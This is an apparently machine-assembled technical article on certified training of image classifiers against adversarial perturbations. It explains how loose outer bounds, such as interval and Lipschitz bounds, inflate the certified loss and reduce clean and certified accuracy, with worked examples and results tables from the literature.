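# The tightness of outer bounds in certified training and its effect on clean and certified accuracy

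## What certified training computes

Certified training trains a neural-network classifier so that a program can later prove that small changes to an input will not change the prediction. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but which the network gets wrong. Training a network on such examples makes it harder to fool, but a better attack might still succeed. A proof covers every alteration up to a stated size, including those from attacks nobody has thought of. So far, networks with such proofs have been less accurate on ordinary inputs than networks without them. How much less accurate depends a good deal on how the training method estimates the worst effect an alteration can have on the prediction.

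### Margins and perturbation sets

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest one. If y is the true class, the margin against another class j is the true class's logit minus the logit of j:

m_j(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x)

The prediction is right when all margins are positive. Suppose a picture of a cat gets the logits 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". Its margins are 1.8 over "dog" and 6.0 over "truck", and an attacker has to push one of them to zero or below.

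The attacker may choose any input in the perturbation set, which contains all inputs within a chosen radius, epsilon (ε), of x. Two distance measures are common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker can change every pixel at once as long as no change exceeds ε. For an input with two coordinates, the ℓ2 set is a disc and the ℓ∞ set is a square, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) illustrate in their survey *SoK*. With thousands of pixels, the sets are a ball and a box. Both norms are conventions that define the attacker's power exactly, but, as Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*, they do not fully capture which images look alike to a person.

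### From the logit image to a proof

The logit image is the set of logit vectors that the network produces from all points in the perturbation set. If all margins are positive throughout the logit image, no allowed perturbation can cause a mistake. But a deep network turns even a ball or box into a complicated shape that takes a lot of computation to describe. Certified methods therefore compute a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the whole logit image. *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) calls this simpler set an outer bound.

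The test then finds the smallest value of each margin over the outer bound. Because the outer bound contains the logit image, this value can't be higher than the margin's smallest value over the logit image. So if the smallest values over the outer bound are all positive, the classifier is right on the entire perturbation set. A method with this property is called sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Soundness depends only on the outer bound containing the logit image. Zhao points out that the larger set must include every output that some input produces, though it may also include outputs that no real input produces.

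A negative lower bound on the margin does not settle whether the network is robust. The point with the negative margin may correspond to a real adversarial example, or it may lie in a part of the outer bound that the network never reaches. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The true class's margin never falls below 0.3, so the network is robust. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network layer by layer, gives a lower bound of −0.6, so the proof fails. The slack is the difference between the true minimum margin and this bound, which is 0.9 here.

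### Estimating the worst loss from below and from above

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The usual choice, cross-entropy, depends on the logits only through the margins:

L = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j))

The sum runs over all wrong classes, and the loss rises whenever any margin falls. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the unperturbed training inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the harder goal of choosing the weights that minimise the average of the worst loss in each input's perturbation set. Finding the worst loss is a maximisation inside the minimisation, and adversarial and certified training differ in what they substitute for the inner maximum.

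Adversarial training searches the perturbation set for an input with high loss and trains on the input it finds. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the set and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the ℓ∞ version, it then moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed step, according to the sign of the gradient. If the result lies outside the perturbation set, PGD moves it to the nearest point inside, and then repeats the update. Because the final point is an allowed input, its loss is at most the worst-case loss over the set.

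Mądry and colleagues give some evidence of how far PGD underestimates the worst-case loss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered closely together. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that such attacks could miss isolated points with much higher loss, which a proof has to rule out.

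Certified training approaches the same maximum from the other side. It takes the worst margins that the outer bound allows, puts them into the loss formula and minimises the result, the certified loss. Real margins are never lower than these, so the real loss is never higher:

loss at the input PGD found ≤ true worst loss ≤ certified loss

In the two-class example above, the true worst loss is ln(1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.55. The certified loss is ln(1 + e^0.6), or about 1.04, so training penalises the network for a misclassification that cannot occur. With more than two classes, the certified loss can also be too high because it takes the worst margin against each wrong class separately, and these may occur at different points. Lee and colleagues note that the combined vector of worst logits may not even lie inside the outer bound.

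### Why the exact value is out of reach

Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU is either on or off. If the state of every ReLU were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear function, and a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, would give the worst margin over a box-shaped perturbation set. But many ReLUs can be in either state across a perturbation set, and n such ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

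Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in its size. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius within which a network is robust.

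Verifiers, the programs that attempt the proof, are either incomplete or complete. An incomplete verifier only computes an outer bound, so it is fast but fails to verify some inputs that are robust. A complete verifier can decide every input given enough time. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, defines a method as sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it can prove every true statement. Complete verifiers usually work by branch and bound. They split the problem, for instance into a case where one ReLU is on and a case where it is off, compute an outer bound for each, and keep splitting the cases that remain undecided.

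A complete verifier needs enough time to settle every problem, so with a time limit it is in practice incomplete, though still far more powerful than a single outer bound. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the field's annual contest, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a limit of six hours in total for all the problems in a benchmark, with no points for a timeout. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. But Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write that hard instances often remain infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

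### Clean, certified and adversarial accuracy

Researchers describe a trained network by up to three percentages, all measured on test inputs that played no part in training:

- *Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Many papers call it natural or standard accuracy.
- *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a verifier proves that the network is right throughout the perturbation set.
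- *Adversarial accuracy* is the share that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack.

The share that is truly robust lies between certified and adversarial accuracy. Every input with a sound proof is truly robust, and every truly robust input survives any attack, so

certified accuracy ≤ truly robust share ≤ adversarial accuracy

The gap between certified and adversarial accuracy varies widely with the training method. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Their PGD-trained network reached 88.67% clean and 72.41% adversarial accuracy. They put its certified accuracy at about 0%, because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test inputs in 1,000 seconds each. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anything up to 72%.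 A network they trained with interval bounds had a clean accuracy of 67.49%, a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an adversarial accuracy of 56.10%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The PGD-trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it.

Certified accuracy also depends on the method used to certify the network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a function of the network, the radius and the certification method, and it depends on the time limit as well. Training and certification can use different methods. Training has to recompute its bound many times for every input, so the bound must be fast to compute, and it must have gradients that training can follow. A verifier runs once on the finished network and can take minutes on one image. Lee and colleagues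 used the same outer bound for both, while more recent work trains with fast interval bounds and uses branch and bound for the final proof (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). Using a different method in training doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof depends only on the finished weights.

### Two meanings of "tight"

A bound is tight when it has little slack. The slack depends on both the bounding method and the network, and papers use "tight" to describe either one.

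Tightness sometimes describes a bounding method. Jovanović and colleagues call one method strictly tighter than another if it gives better bounds on every fixed network and therefore certifies every input the other certifies. They could prove this for only a few pairs of methods. For the rest, they took one ordinarily trained network, raised the perturbation radius step by step, and compared how many inputs each method still certified.

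"Tight" can also describe a method's bounds on a particular network. Interval bounds are loose on most networks but nearly exact on some. In their 2023 paper on interval training, Mao and colleagues measure this by dividing the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs by the width of the box that interval propagation gives. A ratio of 1 means that interval propagation gives the smallest possible box, and a ratio near 0 means that its bounds are almost useless. The tightness of bounds from the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, also depends on the network. Li and colleagues note that these bounds are loose for typical networks but can be tight for networks whose training kept that constant small.

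Training changes the network, so it can make a crude bounding method tight on that network. If two networks are trained with different methods and one reaches higher certified accuracy, the bounds of its method are not necessarily tighter in general. Comparing the methods themselves requires applying both to the same fixed network.

### The standard tests

Nearly all results in this field come from three datasets of small images. The ℓ2 radii below are from Lee and colleagues, and the ℓ∞ radii are from the CTBENCH runs of Mao and colleagues. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

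| Dataset | Images | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28 grey pixels, 10 classes | 1.58 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, 32 × 32 colour pixels, 10 classes | 36/255 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | photographs, 64 × 64 colour pixels, 200 classes | 36/255 | 1/255 |

Certified accuracies for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ cannot be compared, even on the same dataset. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 can change all of them by that amount at once, which moves the image 2/255 × √3072, or about 0.43, in ℓ2 distance. That is about three times an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. But an attacker with that ℓ2 radius can change a single pixel value by 36/255, eighteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a certified accuracy of 50% in one norm cannot be ranked above or below 50%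 in the other.

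## How a loose bound penalises correctly classified inputs

Lee and colleagues write the certified loss in a form that makes the effect of a loose bound easy to trace. They leave the true class's logit alone and raise the logit of each wrong class j by t_j, the largest fall in the margin m_j that the outer bound allows. The result is the worst-translated logit:

z̄_j(x) = z_j(x) + t_j(x), where t_j(x) = m_j(x) − (smallest m_j over the outer bound)

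The cat picture has logits of 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". If the bound allows the margin over "dog" to fall by 2.5 and the margin over "truck" by 3.0, the worst-case logits are 5.0, 5.7 and 2.0, and "dog" has the highest. The cross-entropy is 1.12 at these logits, compared with 0.16 at the original ones.

Training on this vector is sound because the loss there is at least as high as the loss anywhere in the outer bound:

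max L(ζ) over all ζ in the outer bound ≤ L(z̄(x))

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) proves the inequality using two properties of the loss, both of which cross-entropy has. First, adding the same number to all logits must not change the loss, so subtracting the true class's logit from every entry of ζ leaves the loss unchanged and turns each wrong class's entry into minus its margin. Second, the loss must rise when any wrong class's entry rises, so replacing each of these entries with its largest value over the bound cannot lower the loss. For interval bounds, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) builds a vector with these worst-case margins by setting the true class's logit to its lower limit and every other logit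 to its upper limit.

### True fall and slack

The translation t_j is the true fall plus the slack. The true fall is the clean margin minus the smallest margin over the logit image.

The certified loss depends only on the sum of the true worst-case logit difference and the slack in the bound. It can therefore be the same for an input that an attacker can push across the decision boundary and for a safe input with enough slack.

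Consider a classifier with two classes and an input with a clean margin of 3. No allowed perturbation lowers the margin by more than 1, so the input is safe. An exact bound gives a worst margin of 2. A loose bound allows a fall of 4, of which 3 is slack, and gives a worst margin of −1. The loss at a margin m is ln(1 + e^−m). The size of its derivative, 1/(1 + e^m), weights the input's contribution to the next training step.

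| | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Exact bound | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Loose bound | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

The loose bound gives the safe input about six times as much weight as the exact bound does. In ordinary training, an input would get that much weight only if the network misclassified it by a margin of 1.

A bound can be very loose even for a small network. Wong and Kolter densely sampled the perturbation set, at a radius of 0.05, of a network with random weights, two inputs and two outputs. The first logit stayed between 1.81 and 1.85 and the second between −1.33 and −1.29, so the margin of the first class over the second never fell below 3.10. A simple bound that treats each neuron's range separately, layer by layer, gave −11.68 to 13.47 for the first logit and −16.36 to 11.48 for the second. If the first class is the true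 one, this bound allows a margin as low as −23.16, which makes the certified loss about 23, while the true worst loss is about 0.04.

### Multiplying all logits by a constant

A training step can reduce the certified loss by raising the clean margin, reducing the true worst-case drop in that margin, or reducing the slack in the bound. It can also shrink all three together, which is easy but does not help the network distinguish the classes.

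If training multiplies the last layer's weights and biases by a positive number s, every logit is also multiplied by s. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that this changes neither the predictions nor the robustness to attacks, because the highest logit remains the highest everywhere. But it does change the loss. Both the margins and the decreases in margin that the usual bounds allow scale with s. *LiST* (2026), a paper on Lipschitz constants and confidence, uses the same relation when it notes that dividing the logits by a number T divides the network's Lipschitz constant by T. For interval bounds, the width of each logit's interval is proportional to the size of the last layer's weights.

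In the example, the worst margin becomes 2s with the exact bound and −s with the loose one.

| s | Exact robust loss, ln(1 + e^−2s) | Loose certified loss, ln(1 + e^s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | 2.127 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 1.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.974 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.744 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The exact loss falls as s grows, so training with the exact bound would make the network more confident about this input. The loose loss falls as s shrinks, so slack reverses the direction of training, even though the input and the network's predictions are the same in both columns. At s = 0 all logits are equal, and the network is a constant classifier. It has no slack because its output cannot change, whatever the input.

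Training averages the loss over many inputs, some of which will have positive worst margins. The average certified loss is convex in s, and its slope at s = 0 has the opposite sign to the average worst margin over all training inputs and wrong classes. If that average is negative, reducing s lowers the loss until s reaches zero. If it is positive, the best s is above zero, and it is finite as long as at least one worst margin is negative. At s = 0 the logits are equal and the loss is the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 5.30 for two hundred. A network whose certified loss is well above this value can lower it by making its logits equal, so that it no longer distinguishes between the classes.

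Some networks end up predicting the same class for every input. Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 without gradually raising the radius to that value, and no network got beyond 11.35% accuracy. A network that predicts "1" for every image scores exactly that, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. Lee and colleagues also report constant models on Tiny ImageNet, from two methods with loose bounds.

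### From one input to the whole network

Certified networks with useful outputs lose clean accuracy because training changes the shape of the function. All inputs share the same weights, so a training step that reduces the fall in margin the bound allows for one safe input also changes the logits of the others. Rescaling alone can't explain the loss because it doesn't change any predictions.

The effect is easy to quantify for Lipschitz bounds. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two classes' logits. If two images of different classes lie a distance d apart, their margins cannot both exceed Kd/2, because the difference has to change sign between them. Lowering K to reduce the penalty on safe inputs therefore limits the margins of images close to another class, which need the logit difference to change steeply. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting model as less expressive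 and unable to make sharp transitions near the decision boundary. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, attribute the problem to the global Lipschitz constant, which has to hold for all pairs of inputs, even those far apart. They say that training against it regularises the network too strongly, reduces its capacity and lowers clean accuracy.

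Training with interval bounds can reduce a network's capacity by switching off too many neurons. A ReLU whose input stays negative over the whole perturbation set outputs only zero, so its interval has no width and adds no slack in later layers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, found that interval training tends to push many neurons into this state. These neurons contribute nothing to the classification and pass no gradient back.

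Gowal and colleagues found that interval training left most weights close to zero in the first-layer filters, the small grids of weights that a network slides across an image to detect patterns. They concluded that the method strongly limits the network's capacity. The filters alone do not prove that the loose bound was the cause, because adversarial training, which uses no outer bound, also made them sparser than ordinary training did.

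In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tracked the size of the weights as they trained a four-layer MNIST network with a linear relaxation and raised the radius from 0 to 0.3. The norm of the second layer's weights did not grow, and it began to shrink from a radius of about 0.2, while the share of inputs without a proof rose. They conjecture that the linear relaxation regularises the network too strongly. In the same test, the weights kept growing under their own method, CROWN-IBP, without a comparable rise in failed proofs. CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden layers with intervals and the final margins with a linear relaxation, and in this kind of run it gradually shifts to pure interval bounds.

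That result fits poorly with a simple rule that looser bounds do more damage, since interval bounds are usually the looser of the two on a fixed network. They are still the usual choice for training, which De Palma attributes to their favourable optimisation properties. The penalty depends on how loose the bounds remain as the network changes, and training tightens some bounds more easily than others. A later section describes an experiment that varies only looseness.

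### The cost of robustness itself

Even an exact bound, which has no slack, would still reduce clean accuracy on some data. Suppose a cat image and a dog image lie closer together than the radius ε. To classify the cat's whole perturbation set correctly, the network has to label the dog image "cat". It can classify both clean images correctly and be robust on neither, or be robust on one and wrong on the other. If the distance is between ε and 2ε, the network can classify both correctly but be robust on only one. If it is more than 2ε, the network can be robust on both.

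Béthune and colleagues analyse the trade-off for two-class networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For such a network f, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below |f(x)| can change the prediction. This guarantee is exact when f(x) is the signed distance from x to the decision boundary of the most accurate classifier possible. No other classifier of the same accuracy has larger guarantees, so the network has to make more errors to get them.

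They also describe the opposite extreme, the network with the largest average guarantee, where guarantees on misclassified inputs count as negative. They prove that its error can come arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap. This trade-off is harsher than the one certified training normally faces, because an average lets very large guarantees on easy inputs make up for errors on others, whereas certified accuracy gives no credit for robustness beyond ε. They cite evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separable, which suggests that direct conflicts between training images are uncommon there. However, separable classes do not necessarily have a gap of 2ε between them, and a network still needs a boundary that works for new images.

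No one can train a large network on the exact robust loss, so experiments can't split the two costs cleanly. Adversarial training gives a rough comparison, because its loss contains no slack. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
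|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.16% | 0.00% | none obtained |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 48.48% | 29.97% | none obtained |
| Interval bounds | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and interval training lowered it by 35.2. PGD underestimates the worst loss, so robustness may reduce clean accuracy by more than 2.7 points. But the interval-trained network was also much easier to attack, so resistance to attacks cannot explain most of its lost accuracy. Slack in the bound, and the training difficulties that come with it, are a more likely explanation. The gap was smaller on photographs of house numbers at a radius of 0.01, where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.87% to 93.82% and interval training lowered it to 85.18%.

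### Mixing in the clean loss

The most common remedy is to train on a weighted average of two losses. Gowal and colleagues use

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss

and lower κ from 1 to either ½ or 0 during training. Lee and colleagues write the weight on the certified loss as λ and raise it from 0 to 1, so the clean loss has disappeared by the end. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) still uses such a mixture, but there λ is the weight on the clean loss.

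In the two-class example, any κ above ¼ stops training from shrinking the logits to zero. With κ = ½, the mixed loss is lowest when s is about 0.45, so the logits still shrink to less than half their size.

For κ above 0, the mixed loss may be lower than the true worst loss, so a low value no longer guarantees that the network is robust on the training inputs. This does not affect the final proof. Mixing also reduces the weight of real vulnerability and slack by the same factor, so an input with a clean margin of 3 and a true fall of 4 has the same mixed loss as the safe input above.

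Zhang and colleagues measured the exchange on CIFAR-10. The cells below give clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, each for the network that the method trained:

| Training bound and ℓ∞ radius | κ = 0 throughout | κ lowered from 1 to ½ |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 61.46% / 44.79% | 66.23% / 41.52% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 71.52% / 53.97% | 73.81% / 49.47% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 40.59% / 28.78% | 50.99% / 27.32% |
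| CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 45.98% / 33.06% | 54.53% / 30.45% |

At the larger radius, IBP gained 10.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.5 points of certified accuracy. At the smaller radius, CROWN-IBP gained only 2.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.5 points of certified accuracy. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, mixing raised IBP's clean accuracy from 96.55% to 97.88% and its certified accuracy from 90.24% to 91.53%. Minimising the certified loss alone therefore does not always give the highest certified accuracy.

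Changing κ mostly trades a method's clean accuracy against its certified accuracy, whereas changing the bound can change how much clean accuracy the method reaches at a given certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried 33 schedules for κ with each method at a radius of 8/255. At a certified accuracy of 30%, CROWN-IBP had roughly 55% clean accuracy and IBP had roughly 45%. The best κ depends on the method and the radius, and Kaulen and colleagues show that tuning such settings can change the published rankings.

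In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) use networks whose Lipschitz constant is fixed by design, so training cannot shrink it to escape a penalty. Their loss is the ordinary cross-entropy minus a multiple of the certified radius, which rewards larger guarantees. When they applied the radius term to all inputs, it penalised misclassified ones so heavily that the guarantees on the others stayed small. They therefore apply it only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so misclassified inputs are not trained for robustness until the cross-entropy has corrected them. Together with a new activation function, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 4.96 points at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.56 points.

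### Raising the radius gradually

The other standard remedy starts with a radius of zero, where the worst-translated logit equals the ordinary logit, and increases the radius during training. If the allowed fall in the two-class example grows in proportion to the radius, then at a quarter of the final radius the fall is 1 and the worst margin is 2, so training pushes the logits in the right direction. The worst margin becomes negative only beyond three quarters of the final radius, and by then training has had time to enlarge the network's margins and reduce its slack.

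The early phase matters because slack tends to be greatest in an untrained network. Shi and colleagues calculated the factor by which each layer widens the average interval at the start of training. With a common weight initialisation, it is a quarter of the square root of the layer's number of inputs, or 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs, and the factors of successive layers multiply. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes a run in which the interval loss fell from above 10¹⁷ in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data) to 2.67 in the second. The paper also tests gradually increasing both the radius and the weight on the interval loss over 25 epochs. For MTL-IBP, a method that combines interval and adversarial losses, this lowered the best interval loss from 44.50 to 9.89, excluding networks that always output the same class.

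Training with linear relaxations can need a radius schedule too. Wong and Kolter found that some MNIST runs at a radius of 0.1 got stuck, depending on the random initial weights. All of these runs converged when the radius started at 0.05 and reached 0.1 halfway through training.

The main drawback of raising the radius gradually is longer training. Gowal and colleagues spent half of their 100,000 CIFAR-10 training steps raising the radius, and Shi and colleagues cite a later method that used 900 of its 2,000 epochs for the warm-up. Raising the radius too quickly can make training fail. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that interval training on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 no longer converged when the radius rose 2.5 times faster. Even at the original pace, a CIFAR-10 network at 4/255 had no certified test inputs for more than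 100 epochs, although its clean error had dropped quickly. Shi and colleagues shortened training to 160 epochs in total by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals at a stable width, normalising every layer and penalising loose bounds during the warm-up.

The schedule does not change the final objective, so any slack that remains once the radius reaches its target has its full effect. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) gives each input its own radius, the largest at which the current bound can still certify it, up to a common maximum. In the two-class example, this radius is three quarters of the full one. The worst margin there is zero and stays zero when the logits are multiplied by s, so shrinking them no longer lowers the certified loss.

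At a clean accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10, Nurlanov and colleagues' networks had an average certified radius of 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for interval training with one shared radius. The drawback is that their method does not train the network at the full radius on inputs that the bound cannot yet certify at that radius. They still had to raise the maximum gradually, because inputs with large certified radii could over-regularise the network early in training.

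## Spherical and ellipsoidal bounds from the Lipschitz constant

The simplest outer bound for ℓ2 perturbations needs only one number, an upper limit L on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the input moves by at most ε, the logit vector moves by at most εL, so it stays inside a ball of radius εL around the clean logits. For the final proof, L must be at least as large as the true constant.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

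A network applies its layers one after another, so their stretching factors multiply. If one layer can stretch a distance by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together cannot stretch it by more than 6. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its factor is 1. Biases shift all points equally and have no effect. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, which includes convolutions, the factor is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the greatest length that Wu can have when u has length 1. For K linear layers, this gives

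L = ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

Most methods estimate each spectral norm by power iteration. This starts with a random vector u of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by W's transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The multiplications enlarge the part of u that lies along W's direction of greatest stretch more than the rest, so u gradually turns towards that direction and the length of Wu approaches the norm. For a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) and a starting vector of (1, 0), the successive estimates are 2.236, 2.287 and 2.288, and the last is correct to three decimals.

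*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) runs only one iteration per training step. It keeps u from one step to the next, which works because the weights change little in between. This adds about as much computation as one more image in each training batch.

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small, which can lead to certifying inputs that are not robust. An underestimate is harmless during training but not in the final proof, so Tsuzuku and colleagues derive a margin of error to add to the estimate. With 128 random starting vectors, the chance that the corrected value is still too small is below 10⁻¹². In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) prefers Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above and is safe to stop at any point.

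Murray also shows that rounding errors can invalidate a proof even when L is correct, because the proof assumes that the network computes with exact numbers. On three networks with ordinary rounding, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii. But someone who controls the weights can enlarge the rounding errors without changing L. After such a change to an MNIST network, the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those images, a search found an image within that radius that the network classified differently, so the slack in the bound did not absorb the rounding errors.

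### The sphere and the factor √2

The ball limits how far the whole logit vector can move, whereas the proof needs a limit on each margin. Suppose an attack lowers the true class's logit by a and raises a wrong class's logit by b. The margin falls by a + b, and the ball requires that

a² + b² ≤ (εL)²

Under this limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal. Each is then εL/√2, and the margin falls by √2 × εL. The network is therefore right on the whole perturbation set if

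m_j(x) > √2 × εL for every wrong class j

Equivalently, dividing the smallest margin by √2 × L gives the certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to distances in any ℓp norm, where the factor is 2^(1−1/p). For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because both logits can move by the full amount at once. Once L is known, certifying an input takes a single pass through the network.

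### The ellipsoid

The spherical bound treats the last layer like all the others and keeps only its norm. But the last layer is linear and its weights are known, so its effect on each margin can be computed exactly. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore stop the ball one layer earlier. Let h be the output of the layer before last. On the perturbation set, h stays within a ball of radius

ρ = ε × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_(K−1)‖

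The last layer maps this ball to an ellipsoid in the space of logits. If w_i is the row of the last weight matrix W that computes the logit of class i, the margin between classes i and j is (w_i − w_j)·h plus a constant. Over a ball of radius ρ, such an expression can fall by at most

ρ × ‖w_i − w_j‖

The margin falls by exactly this much when h moves a distance ρ directly against w_i − w_j. The last step therefore adds no slack to the bound on any single margin, and any remaining slack comes from the ball in the previous layer.

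The ellipsoid is never looser than the sphere, because any point within ρ of the clean h maps to a point within ρ‖W‖ = εL of the clean logits, so the ellipsoid lies inside the sphere. The same is true of the margin tests, since ‖w_i − w_j‖ is never more than √2 × ‖W‖. The two tests agree only if the last layer stretches most in the direction that raises one of the two logits and lowers the other by the same amount.

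In this example, ρ is 1 and the last layer has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The layer's spectral norm is 2.288, and the difference between its rows, (1, −1), has length 1.41.

| Bound | Largest fall in the margin | Worst margin if the clean margin is 2 | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | √2 × 2.288 = 3.24 | −1.24 | 1.49 |
| Ellipsoid | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Only the ellipsoid certifies the input. Its longest semi-axis equals the sphere's radius, 2.288, but lies in a direction in which both logits rise together, so the margin changes by only 0.74 along it. The sphere allows a move of the same length in every direction, including the one that reduces the margin most.

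### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues turn either test into a training method by adding the allowed fall to the logit of every wrong class and computing the usual loss. This added amount, t_j in the notation of the worst-translated logit, is √2 × εL for the sphere and ρ‖w_y − w_j‖ for the ellipsoid. Because L depends on the weights, the gradient of the loss also pushes the layers' norms down. The product of norms includes batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron's output. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that these layers can cancel the limit in methods that limit only the weights.

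They measured how much of the slack this training removes from a small MNIST network. The table splits the gap between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack into three factors, where a factor of 1 means no gap.

| Source of the gap | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms, compared with the steepest slope found anywhere | 39.9 | 1.42 |
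| Steepest slope found anywhere, compared with the steepest near the input | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Steepest slope near the input, compared with the smallest attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

They found the slopes by searching, so the true maxima may be higher and the split between the rows is approximate. But the layer product clearly accounts for most of the gap in the ordinary network, and training removes nearly all of it. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is more than the median size of the smallest attacks they found on the ordinary network, 0.97. On a larger network for photographs of house numbers, training lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points, and the median certified radius was only 0.029. A later section compares the method's certified accuracy with that of a tighter bound.

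### Where the remaining slack comes from

The layer product is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely the case. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *SeqLip*, a method in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), reduces this slack by accounting for how closely these directions align in successive layers.

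The product also does not depend on which ReLUs are active. Huang and colleagues point out that if a ReLU stays off on the whole perturbation set, the corresponding rows and columns of the neighbouring weight matrices can be deleted, which never increases a spectral norm. In the example above, if the first of the two neurons feeding the last layer stays off, the last layer's norm drops from 2.288 to 1.

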